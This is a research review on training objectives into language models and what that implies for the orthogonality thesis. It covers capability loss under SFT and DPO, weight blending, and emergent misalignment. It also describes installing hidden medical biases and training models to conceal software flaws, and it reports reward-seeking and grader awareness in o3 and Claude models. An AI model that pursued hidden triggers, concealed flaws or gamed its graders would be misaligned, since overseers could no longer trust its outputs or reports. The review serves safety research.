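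Another version of GPT-4.1 learned individually harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked "Who are you?", it often answered as Hitler. But it was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?", so it had learned to mention Hitler more than to adopt his identity.

To compare coherence with ability, Graham and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

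| Version of GPT-4.1 | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Original | 94% |
| Hitler biography | 95% |
| Left-leaning or right-leaning economics answers | 94–95% |
| Insecure code | 78% |
| Insecure code, with reasoning added to the training examples | 93% |
| Cheating on how tasks are scored | 74% |

A model can keep or recover its measured ability without being coherent. The Hitler model was as good at mathematics as GPT-4.1 but contradicted itself much more. Adding reasoning to the insecure-code examples restored nearly all the lost mathematical ability, but the model trained on them still held about 1.9 positions per question.

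The training data also affected coherence when the intended slant stayed the same. Mixing harmless data into the economics training restored coherence to the original model's level, while rewriting the answers in a chattier tone made no difference. Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials. Anyone relying on this remedy should also check that the slant is still as strong, since a weaker slant would leave fewer slanted claims for the model's other answers to contradict. The test questions may also favour ordinary chat models, because their developers trained them to answer many such questions consistently.

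### The same aim, trained in different ways

Wang and colleagues installed the same aims by different methods, which helps separate the damage caused by an aim from the damage caused by its training. They started with copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B that other researchers had released. Each copy had been trained by SFT to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car.

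The released models' MT-Bench score was 85.7% of the base model's. They did worse on a test of how natural their reasoning looked, which measures how often a judge model can distinguish it from the base model's reasoning. A score of 100% means the judge did no better than chance, and 0% means it was always right. The released models averaged 46.7%, so the judge was right roughly three times in four.

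Wang and colleagues then taught the same rules to 80 fresh copies with DPO. Knowledge, conversation and natural reasoning all improved significantly. The original training data had taught the models to answer with a single word, which was clearly one cause of the original damage, and one of those models wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision.

Their own medical models allow a closer comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, they installed the three biases described earlier, which link women to arthritis, young patients to aggressive treatment, and Asian patients to low doses. To count as a success, a model had to show the arthritis bias in at least 75% of questions about women and at most 5% of the matched questions. For the other two biases, the thresholds were 60% and 30%, because the base model already chose the target answer about a quarter of the time.

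Besides MMLU, every model answered 100 general medical questions. The table gives the successful models' average scores as a percentage of the base model's score. "Chat" means the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary conversation data, and "blended" is a method explained below.

| Training method | Medical score, age bias | Medical score, race bias | Medical score, gender bias | MMLU, age bias |
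|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.1% | 89.1% | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| SFT with chat | 71.2% | 85.8% | 95.7% | 87.9% |
| DPO | 87.5% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| DPO with chat | 93.5% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| DPO, blended | 92.1% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 97.8% |

Training the age bias by SFT lowered the models' medical scores by about a quarter but their MMLU scores by less than 7%. Someone who tested only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage, which was in the subject the training covered. Experimenters should therefore test the abilities closest to the trained objective as well as general ones.

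DPO did less damage than SFT for all three biases. Wang and colleagues suspected this was because the DPO loss keeps a model close to its starting point. To test this, they added a penalty to SFT for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The penalty made the biases somewhat easier to install but changed the medical scores by no more than 1.5 points, compared with 9 to 12 points for DPO in the same comparison. It is still unclear why DPO does less damage.

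DPO can also ruin a model. Wang and colleagues combined it with some of the SFT loss on the chosen answers, as Maiya and colleagues had done. When Wang and colleagues left out the SFT loss, 43% of responses from the age-bias models and 70% from the race-bias models contained no readable answer. Some models repeated one token endlessly, and others stopped after a few words.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data because the models picked up its style, which made their reasoning look less natural in all six comparisons. With one dataset, 11.1% of their mathematical reasoning contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the base model. But the table shows that DPO with chat data preserved medical ability at least as well as DPO alone. The advice is therefore better suited to research on detecting hidden aims than to tests of orthogonality, where losing medical ability is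 a bigger problem than reasoning in bullet points.

### Blending the trained model with its base

Once a model has learned an aim, an experimenter can undo part of the training by averaging its weights with those of the base model:

W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_trained

Setting q = 1 gives the trained model, and q = 0 gives the base model. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the trained one, blending at q = 0.8 gives 0.58. For a LoRA adapter, blending means multiplying the adapter's contribution by q, so an experimenter can easily try many values without further training.

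Blending is useful only if the aim fades more slowly than the damage. Wang and colleagues traced this for one model with the age bias:

- Without blending, it chose aggressive treatment for 72% of the young patients, and its medical score was 82% of the base model's.
- At values of q down to 0.8, it did so for 74% to 76% of them, and no more often than before for other patients.
- At 0.6 and below, the bias fell under the 60% needed to count as a success.
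- Over the whole range, the medical score climbed to 97% of the base model's.

The test had 50 questions about young patients, so the slight rise in the bias amounts to one or two answers and is probably chance. The increase to 97% also overstates what blending can achieve, because it includes blends that had lost too much of the bias. Among age-bias models that still passed, blending raised the average medical score from 87.5% to 92.1%. It made little difference for the other two biases, where DPO had done little damage.

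The bias probably survives mild blending because a model picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability. If training has made the biased answer far more probable than the others, blending can narrow the gap without changing which answer the model picks. Blending might do more damage to an aim that requires a long plan, since a small weakening at each step could add up. Nobody appears to have tried blending on such an aim.

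### Two newer models with little damage

Training damaged some models from October 2026 much less than earlier ones. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues ran Arcadia Alignment's tests on Kimi K2.6 at each stage of training it to maximise help to all people over time. Its knowledge and its prediction of web text hardly changed. Its μ-decisiveness fell significantly, but by much less than in the earlier models. Almost all of that fall came during SDF and SFT rather than the later reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models, with 27 billion and 397 billion parameters, had similarly small losses.

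Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to keep quiet about certain flaws in software, and compared its general abilities with those of the base model:

| Test | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96% | 97% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 90% | 90% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 76% | 86% |
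| Programming (HumanEval) | 98% | 97% |

The apparent gain in science could be chance, because the researchers used only 100 questions and the margins of error overlap. For the same reason, the test could have missed a loss of a few points. But a loss as large as the insecure-code model's 16-point drop in mathematics would have shown up.

These models were larger and newer than most of the earlier ones, and the researchers trained them in different ways, so no single cause explains the improvement. Kimi's aim may also have helped, because it extended the helpfulness the model already had and so probably conflicted less with its existing behavior than a wholly foreign aim would have.

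### How much of the damage comes from the aim

If two methods install the same aim and one does less damage to the model's capabilities, the difference is due to the method. The damage that remains under the best known method is the most that the aim itself could cause, and a better method might reduce it further.

In the medical models, little of the capability loss can be attributed to the objectives themselves. The average loss in medical score was smaller with DPO and chat data than with SFT, by about 75% for the age bias, 89% for the gender bias and 98% for the race bias. These figures are rough because some of the averages cover fewer than ten models, but the loss shrank for all three biases.

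Part of the remaining drop in accuracy may come from the objective itself. A model that favours aggressive treatment for the young will get some medical questions wrong however well it knows medicine. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by making the biased answer medically correct in half of the training examples with the trigger, because a model that learned only from wrong answers would have lost too much accuracy.

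There is less evidence about coherence. The economics models became coherent again when Graham and colleagues kept the slant but changed the data around it, which suggests that the method caused much of the harm there too. But Wang and colleagues did not measure preference coherence in the medical models, and nobody has compared several methods of installing an aim that conflicts sharply with what a model already values. Such an aim might reduce coherence however careful the training is, because the model's old values would still conflict with it. Graham and colleagues suspect that this conflict is why their models sometimes gave kind reasons for malicious plans.

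### Why lost coherence matters more than a lost mark

A model that loses two points on MMLU moves slightly down the intelligence axis of Bostrom's graph. It is still capable, and if it has the chosen goal, it is still evidence that capability and that goal can coexist. A model that seeks power in one conversation and the good of the world in the next has no clear position on the goal axis. Even with perfect benchmark scores, it would be weak evidence for the thesis, because nobody could say which goal it was pursuing.

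Incoherent preferences also make an agent less effective. If a model would pay a little to swap coffee for tea, tea for juice, and juice for coffee, a trader could repeat these swaps until the model ran out of money. This is a weakness in intelligence as Bostrom defines it, which includes skill at finding means to ends, but no knowledge test would reveal it.

However, μ-decisiveness can fall without a loss of coherence. Bostrom's AI that cares only about counting grains of sand would have no opinion on most pairs of 500 everyday items, so it would score close to zero even though its preferences were perfectly consistent. The more completely an experimenter installed such a goal, the more damaged the model would look on this measure.

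The published models were not single-minded in this way, and indifference does not easily explain the contradictions that Graham and colleagues found, so for these models the falls probably do reflect damage. Testing a model with a truly narrow goal would require pairs of outcomes that differ in how far they serve the goal, such as more or fewer grains counted. The model should choose the better outcome every time, whatever else the two options contain.

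## Keeping the objective narrow

Training a model towards one aim can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, even if its abilities survive. The trained behaviour can appear where it doesn't belong, as when a model whose aim involves submarines mentions them in a bedtime story. The model can also start to behave badly in ways that no training example showed, such as by being cruel. Counting mentions of submarines would not detect cruelty, so an experimenter has to test for both kinds of change.

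### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly across many contexts after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

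The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on the 48 questions the team preregistered. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so practice at writing code was not the cause. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Without that explanation, the assistant in the training examples seemed to be giving insecure code to a user who didn't know it was insecure.

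Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made a similar comparison using advice. They trained four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned. When they trained the models on good advice about the same subjects instead, the rate never exceeded 0.5%.

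In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour often differed greatly in which kinds had become more common. Anyone claiming that an objective stayed narrow should therefore test several kinds of behaviour separately and compare the model with one trained on harmless answers to the same prompts.

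### Bad advice about medicine and nothing else

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn a harmful task without the broader misbehaviour. In preliminary experiments, they fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, but about 40% of its answers to general questions were also misaligned.

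The first remedy was to mix good advice on other subjects into the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Removing the broad misalignment took about twelve good examples for every bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives the usual form of such a loss:

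L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + λ E_x[ D_KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

- L_SFT(θ) is the ordinary SFT loss, here on the bad medical advice.
- x is a prompt on which the experimenter wants the model to stay the same, here a question about something other than medicine. E_x means the average over these prompts.
- π_θ and π_ref are the model in training and its frozen original, as in the DPO loss.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' predictions differ.
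- λ sets how much the penalty counts. If it is zero, only the SFT loss remains.

For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the possible next tokens z, the divergence is:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log( P(z) / Q(z) )

Suppose someone asks what to do with their savings, and the original model gives a sensible next word a probability of 0.9 and a reckless one 0.1. If training doesn't change these probabilities, the divergence is zero. If they move to 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.04, and at 0.5 each it is about 0.51. The penalty therefore discourages large changes much more than small ones. It does not apply to medical questions, so training can still change the model's answers there.

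To get suitable prompts, Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example as a closely parallel one on another subject, such as finance. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. This shows that a model can learn a narrow solution.

A score of zero did not always mean that training had stayed narrow. Some models trained with a weaker penalty scored zero on the general test but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general tendency, but just too weakly for it to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty stayed narrow under the same scaling. For a LoRA adapter, this check is as easy as blending and works the same way, but with q greater than 1.

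### Why training favours the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions to see why ordinary training leads to the general one. They did this for three sizes of add-on, from a single vector to a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

They measured efficiency by scaling each solution up and down and recording its loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller change to the weights to do so. To measure stability, they replaced part of each solution with noise:

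x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

Here x is the trained weights, y is random noise at right angles to them, and ε sets the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of x remains. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data, the narrow models became broadly misaligned.

The general solution fits the medical data better, which is odd because training on that data doesn't reward bad behaviour elsewhere. One possible explanation is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and its mistakes sharply increase its loss. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.11. A narrow model does the same for 95% of medical questions, but misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01.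 Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 4.61, or about 0.33, three times that of the general model.

A critic objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. The reply was that even slight doubt, such as whether a question about a sore jaw is medical or dental, makes a narrow model hedge where a general one does not have to. This is still a hypothesis, which could be tested by checking whether narrow models are less confident in their bad advice when a question is less obviously medical.

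Changing the learning-rate schedule might conceivably lead training to a narrow solution without any penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with schedules that declined smoothly, restarted or cycled. They looked for any run that learned the financial data better than another run but also behaved better on general questions.

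The largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but it shrank to about 1.5 to 4 points with 200 or more, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. None of the schedules produced a clearly better narrow solution. However, the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have reached similar solutions.

Stopping training early is more promising. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Misalignment, where it appeared, came late in training. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment had learned, on average, 93% of what the model learned about writing insecure code by the end of training.

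This can be reconciled with the claim that narrow misalignment is hard if the narrow stage is temporary. Soligo and colleagues' narrowly misaligned models also became generally misaligned when they were trained further without constraints. Similarly, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment eventually returned with longer training, even under constraints that had prevented it at first.

### What it costs to keep training narrow

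Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several safeguards. These are some of their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice:

| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Divergence penalty on the medical data | 1.6% | 35.8% |
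| "Evil" pattern added during training | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| 5% ordinary conversations, chosen at random | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% ordinary conversations, specially selected | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Their divergence penalty, unlike the one above, applies to the training data itself. It therefore makes the intended behaviour harder to install, as the medical column shows. The "evil" pattern is internal activity typical of a malicious character. The experimenter adds it during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce it themselves, and leaves it out afterwards.

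The researchers selected conversations whose answers were much less likely under models already misaligned by other data than under the original model. They discarded refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. This method kept the bad advice and removed most of the spillover.

Even the randomly chosen conversations helped a good deal, whereas Soligo and colleagues' models stayed broadly misaligned even when good advice made up a far larger share of the training data. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two teams used different models and data and each figure in the table comes from a single run. The results suggest that narrow training is easier than Soligo and colleagues' title implies, at least for an experimenter who can accept a rate of 1% or 2%.

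A penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. With ordinary training, the model answered between 30% and 38% of the problems correctly, but with the penalty it never exceeded 1%. A penalty could likewise stop a model from learning an objective that requires unusual answers.

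*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) shows the trade-off in another setting, where a student model learned from a teacher's responses. Without a penalty, 29.6% of the student's answers were misaligned. The strongest divergence penalty cut this to 3.6% but lowered accuracy on the intended task by 12.3 percentage points. A penalty on drift along only one internal direction reduced misalignment to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. This targeting requires knowing in advance which unwanted trait to watch for.

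### A character the model already represents

None of this explains why a single solution covers bad medical advice, insecure code and praise for dictators. Many researchers explain it with the persona view discussed earlier, in which fine-tuning strengthens a reckless or malicious character that the model learned in pretraining.

Nadaf looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so the difference in the model's internal activity reflected its representation of the speaker. The difference patterns from four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random patterns would.

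Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, removing this shared pattern from its activity throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Removing the pattern also reduced the bad advice that the training was meant to teach from 90% to zero, so it did not produce a narrow model. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one field may itself be part of the character. The two results are less independent than they look, because both rely on the same judge's alignment scores.

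Vetter and colleagues found features with similar effects in all four of their models. The clearest example was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that is active when a user tries to make a chatbot "evil". Strengthening it in a model trained on good advice made 62% of the answers misaligned, a higher share than any of the harmful fine-tuning produced. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

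They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on them did. Perhaps training on text about villains changes a model's behavior only when the assistant talks like a villain in that text.

### How fragile the effect is

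Small details of the fine-tuning data matter a great deal, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply swap one character for another. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

The misbehaviour is also uneven. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training questions. The trained model's answers tended to be more malicious when the questions were closer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were only prompted to act maliciously showed no such pattern, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that training switches the model's persona. Their evidence counts against a complete switch,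 but it is compatible with a persona that training strengthens more in some contexts than in others.

Model size also matters, at least when the training data is insecure code. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The subtly harmful advice that Vetter and colleagues used had a clear effect on much smaller models, so a model that stays aligned after training on one dataset may not stay aligned after training on another.

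Reports that the effect is easy to reverse may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and make the model resistant to further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

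### What the behaviour implies about the agent

Simplicity can explain why training settles on a broad solution, but not which data will lead to one. A rival explanation is that the model in effect treats its training examples as evidence of what sort of agent would produce them. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but someone who writes the same code for a security class is probably a teacher.

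The security-course control supports this explanation, though Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast in Qwen2.5-14B. In that model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. The insecure version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers at the first step of training, but this difference did not show in the model's later behaviour.

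Newer evidence comes from training on harmless false statements. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The share of its replies to unrelated questions that were misaligned was 4% after training on mildly wrong answers and over 60% after training on the most absurd ones. An honest person can make a small mistake, but someone who confidently gives absurd answers is either joking or lying. This result alone does not rule out simplicity, since absurd answers may also require a larger change to the model.

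Their other experiment separates the explanations better. They taught the model 12 false facts, one at a time, in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. The other came from a model that had been given text describing a world in which the fact was true. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so both sets contained only questions and answers asserting the same falsehood.

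For 11 of the 12 facts, the answers written under instruction caused more misalignment. With these answers, misalignment was also higher when the trained model still represented the true fact more strongly (a correlation of 0.96). The implied-agent explanation predicts this difference, because a speaker who knows a claim is false is lying, whereas one who believes it is only mistaken. Simplicity does not obviously predict it, because the narrow lesson is the same single fact in both cases.

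The evidence is not decisive. The two sets of answers differed in wording, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true, an explanation that need not involve any character. Nobody appears to have applied Soligo and colleagues' measures of efficiency and stability to both sets. If the narrow solution were equally inefficient and unstable for both but only one set caused misalignment, simplicity could not be the whole explanation. Both accounts may also be partly right, in that the data may determine which characters fit while simplicity makes training favour a character over a special rule.

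### Why some aims are harder to keep narrow

The three quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* needed no penalty and rarely appeared in answers to unrelated prompts. A taste for Italian food or an interest in submarines has little connection to a person's honesty or kindness, so there is no obvious bad character for training to strengthen. The comparison is imperfect because the leakage test measured only the quirks themselves and would have missed other changes in behavior.

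Training on harmless content can still have broad effects, so an experimenter cannot predict spillover just by asking whether the objective would hurt anyone. Li and colleagues also used a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it produced some emergent misalignment.

Some narrow aims are harder to install than others. A few hundred preference pairs may be enough to instil a fondness for submarines, but for bad medical advice the experimenter also needs a penalty or carefully chosen extra data, and has to check that the wider tendency is absent rather than suppressed. If a harmful aim spreads under ordinary fine-tuning, that shows only that the broad solution was easier to learn, since Soligo and colleagues obtained a narrow model from the same kind of data once they penalised changes elsewhere.

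## What installed objectives add to the evidence from removed refusals

Removing refusals takes away a restraint and usually leaves the model's ability almost intact. Installing objectives supports a stronger argument for the orthogonality thesis, because experimenters can train copies of one model towards different aims and compare them.

### The argument

1. Experimenters choose several aims in advance and use the same method to train copies of one capable model towards them. Each copy comes to pursue its own aim.
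2. Each copy keeps most of the original model's ability.
3. If ability determined a model's aim, copies with about the same ability would have the same aim.
4. Therefore ability did not determine the aims of these copies.

Removing a model's refusals can show that its abilities survive a change of values. Experiments that install an objective add the premise about different aims, which refusal removal cannot supply because it gives the model no new aim to compare with others.

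A few successful fine-tuned copies support only a modest conclusion, because they would not reveal whether capability rules out some objectives or makes them much harder to hold.

### How well the experiments support the premises

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. These versions are the best evidence that copies of one model can pursue different aims. The researchers' checks did not cover the copies' general ability.

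The best evidence that ability survives comes from other models. Wang and colleagues used their gentlest methods to install three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model kept more than 90% of its medical score on average. But each bias only links a type of patient to a type of answer, so it is more like a habit than an objective.

An experiment by Graham and colleagues comes closest to holding everything else fixed. They tested two versions of GPT-4.1 that had learned to answer technical economics questions with opposite political slants. Both versions did as well as the original at school mathematics, so intelligence alone cannot explain why their slants differ.

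Versions that were also trained on an equal amount of ordinary data were coherent too. In another test, Graham and colleagues asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. The mixed-data versions answered as consistently as ordinary chat models, while the model trained on insecure code contradicted itself on every question.

| Models | Different aims from one method | Evidence of an objective | Ability compared with the original |
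|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | None | None | Average scores usually almost unchanged |
| GPT-4.1, economics | Two opposite slants | Weak | Mathematics unchanged |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | Three biases | Weak | Over 90% of the medical score with the best methods |
| gpt-oss-120b, authorities | Three authorities | Fairly good | Not among the checks |

No row has strong entries in every column. Accepting the argument therefore requires assuming either that the gpt-oss copies kept their ability or that the economics models could have acquired real objectives without losing more ability. The first assumption is plausible, since the copies could still write Python programs and their fine-tuning trained only small adapters. Standard ability tests on the three copies would be an easy way to check it.

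### What the argument supports

Installing objectives through fine-tuning gives some support to the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. Each success shows that one more goal is compatible with the model's level of ability.

The evidence gives less support to Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which a goal adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of achieving it. Some aims take more work to install than others for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to achieve. Bad medical advice is easy to give, for instance, but training a model to give it without broader misbehaviour took a special penalty. In the strong form's favour, installing an aim often takes only a few thousand examples, and much of the lost ability comes from the training method rather than the aim.

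The argument does not support the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the models people actually build, because the experimenters chose the goals they installed.

### The ability came first

All these experiments began with a model that was already capable. They show that people can move a model along the goal axis of Bostrom's graph by replacing or adding an aim, but not that a model could become intelligent while pursuing that aim.

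*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* focuses on whether anyone could realistically create a general intelligence with a given specific goal. Its answer so far is "no", at least for narrow goals. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines represent nothing beyond the board. Each case is weak evidence that a narrow goal provides too little information to teach a system general skills. Enormous computing power might overcome this, but the essay is about what is practical.

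That evidence covers only systems that have to become intelligent through training on the narrow goal alone, such as a blank network rewarded only for planting oak trees. A developer could instead train a system broadly until it is capable and then install the oak-planting goal. The installation experiments suggest that this approach is practical for at least some goals. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, so the order in which a system acquires them doesn't matter.

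The objection still applies to a system that must keep learning. Further training often weakened or erased installed aims, even when the training was unrelated to them. If an aim disappears whenever developers improve the model, the model will not become much more intelligent while keeping that aim.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because they found that reinforcement learning did little further damage to the abilities of a model that already had its installed objective. This shows that ability can survive such training, but not that it can grow, since the experiment was not designed to make the model more capable.

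In theory, a model with almost any long-term goal might seek high scores to stop developers from changing that goal, and so gain ability as fast as any other model. A developer could test this by installing a goal in an early checkpoint, finishing capability training on both that checkpoint and an unmodified copy, and comparing how much each learned. The developer would also have to check whether the first model still had the goal at the end.

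### Arbitrary within what the model can represent

Researchers could describe every installed aim in words, as their methods required. Teaching by example needs a model that can act out the aim, and SDF needs documents about it.

Højmark and colleagues chose authorities that they expected any capable model to have a concept of. The user is the person the model talks to, the grader assigns its rewards, and the developer trains it. They added a fictional European law as a control because it played no such role for the model, and they did not train any copy of the model to serve it.

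A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests a similar limit for language models in general. In the commenter's view, they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, roughly any goal a human might have. If that is right, the experiments sample from a large set of human-like goals and provide no evidence about goals outside it.

According to a broader argument, an agent's concepts limit its possible goals. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid places that are too hot or too cold, but it cannot want a job, because it has no concept of a job. A much more intelligent agent will have more concepts, but it will still be smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to simplify the world to think about it. Some goals will therefore always be too complicated for it to represent.

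Concepts also change as an agent learns. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that values depend partly on an agent's language, its architecture and how it divides up the world, so improving its thinking can change its values. Suppose a model wants people to plant oak trees. Once it learns more biology, it has to decide whether a hybrid counts as an oak, or whether an acorn that never sprouts counts as planted, and its original aim may not settle either question.

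Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* also describes the extreme alternative to orthogonality, the "diagonality thesis", which holds that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects it, pointing out that standard theories of ideal rationality do not specify an agent's utility function. The installation experiments provide little evidence about convergence because they compare copies with similar ability. Testing for convergence would require installing the same aim in models of increasing ability and checking whether their interpretations of it still matched.

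The worm is a counterexample to a completely literal version of the thesis, but Armstrong had already excluded goals that are too complicated for the agent. The limit also matters least for the highly capable models that prompted the debate. They have a vast number of concepts, including grains of sand and paperclips, and many goals built from those concepts would be pointless or terrible for people. A model's intelligence can therefore be a poor guide to its goals even if it can't have every possible goal.

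An experimenter could teach a model an invented category by example, using a rule with no short description in English, and then train the model to bring about things in that category. If this worked as well as installing an equally demanding objective about oak trees, installed objectives would not have to come ready-made from human writing.

### Some aims took hold less well

The copy of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four kinds of programming task. The same method worked better for the other two authorities, so a critic could argue that goals and intelligence are not fully separable.

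But the original model already leaned towards the grader, so the user's wishes may have been harder to install only because that required a larger change.

This explanation predicts that different models will resist different aims. Kimi K2.5, for example, barely favoured the grader before its training on flawed coding tasks, so it might more easily learn to please users. To test this, researchers could install the same set of aims in equally capable models from several developers. If one aim failed in all of them, something the models share, such as their ability or the human writing they learned from, would become a more likely cause.

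Published successes may also make installation look easier than it is. Wang and colleagues compared only models that had acquired the intended bias. That is suitable for comparing training methods, but estimating how many objectives a model can acquire would require counting the failures too.

### Capability training favoured one aim

Reward-seeking grew during the o3 training run even though the run was meant to improve capabilities and nobody chose reward-seeking as a goal. In that run, at least, the model's aims and abilities did not vary independently.

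Højmark and colleagues think this will happen often, because working out what the grader rewards earns high scores on almost any task. Adding more kinds of task may not make training favor the intended aim, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards can score just as well without that aim.

They also cite evidence from newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of grading, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude Fable 5's internal representations of environments that were easy to cheat in differed from those of other environments, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So part of what looked like ability at those tasks depended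 on its representation of the grader.

The trend does not appear everywhere. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints both reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, even though the late checkpoint was more sensitive to beliefs about the grader.

A defender of orthogonality can accept all of this. Height and weight are correlated, but some tall people are thin. Similarly, training could move copies of gpt-oss-120b away from its original lean towards the grader. The correlation is evidence against the claim that capability and goals are unrelated in practice, but not against the claim about which pairings are possible. The correlation may still matter more to a developer, who has to deal with the aims that training tends to produce.

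### Possible aims and likely aims

Installing an aim in a model shows that a model can have that aim, but not that models will acquire it without being deliberately trained to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes some of the confusion about the orthogonality thesis to the word "orthogonal", which many readers take to mean "uncorrelated". That reading would imply that AI systems are extremely unlikely to have good aims, which no number of deliberate installations could establish.

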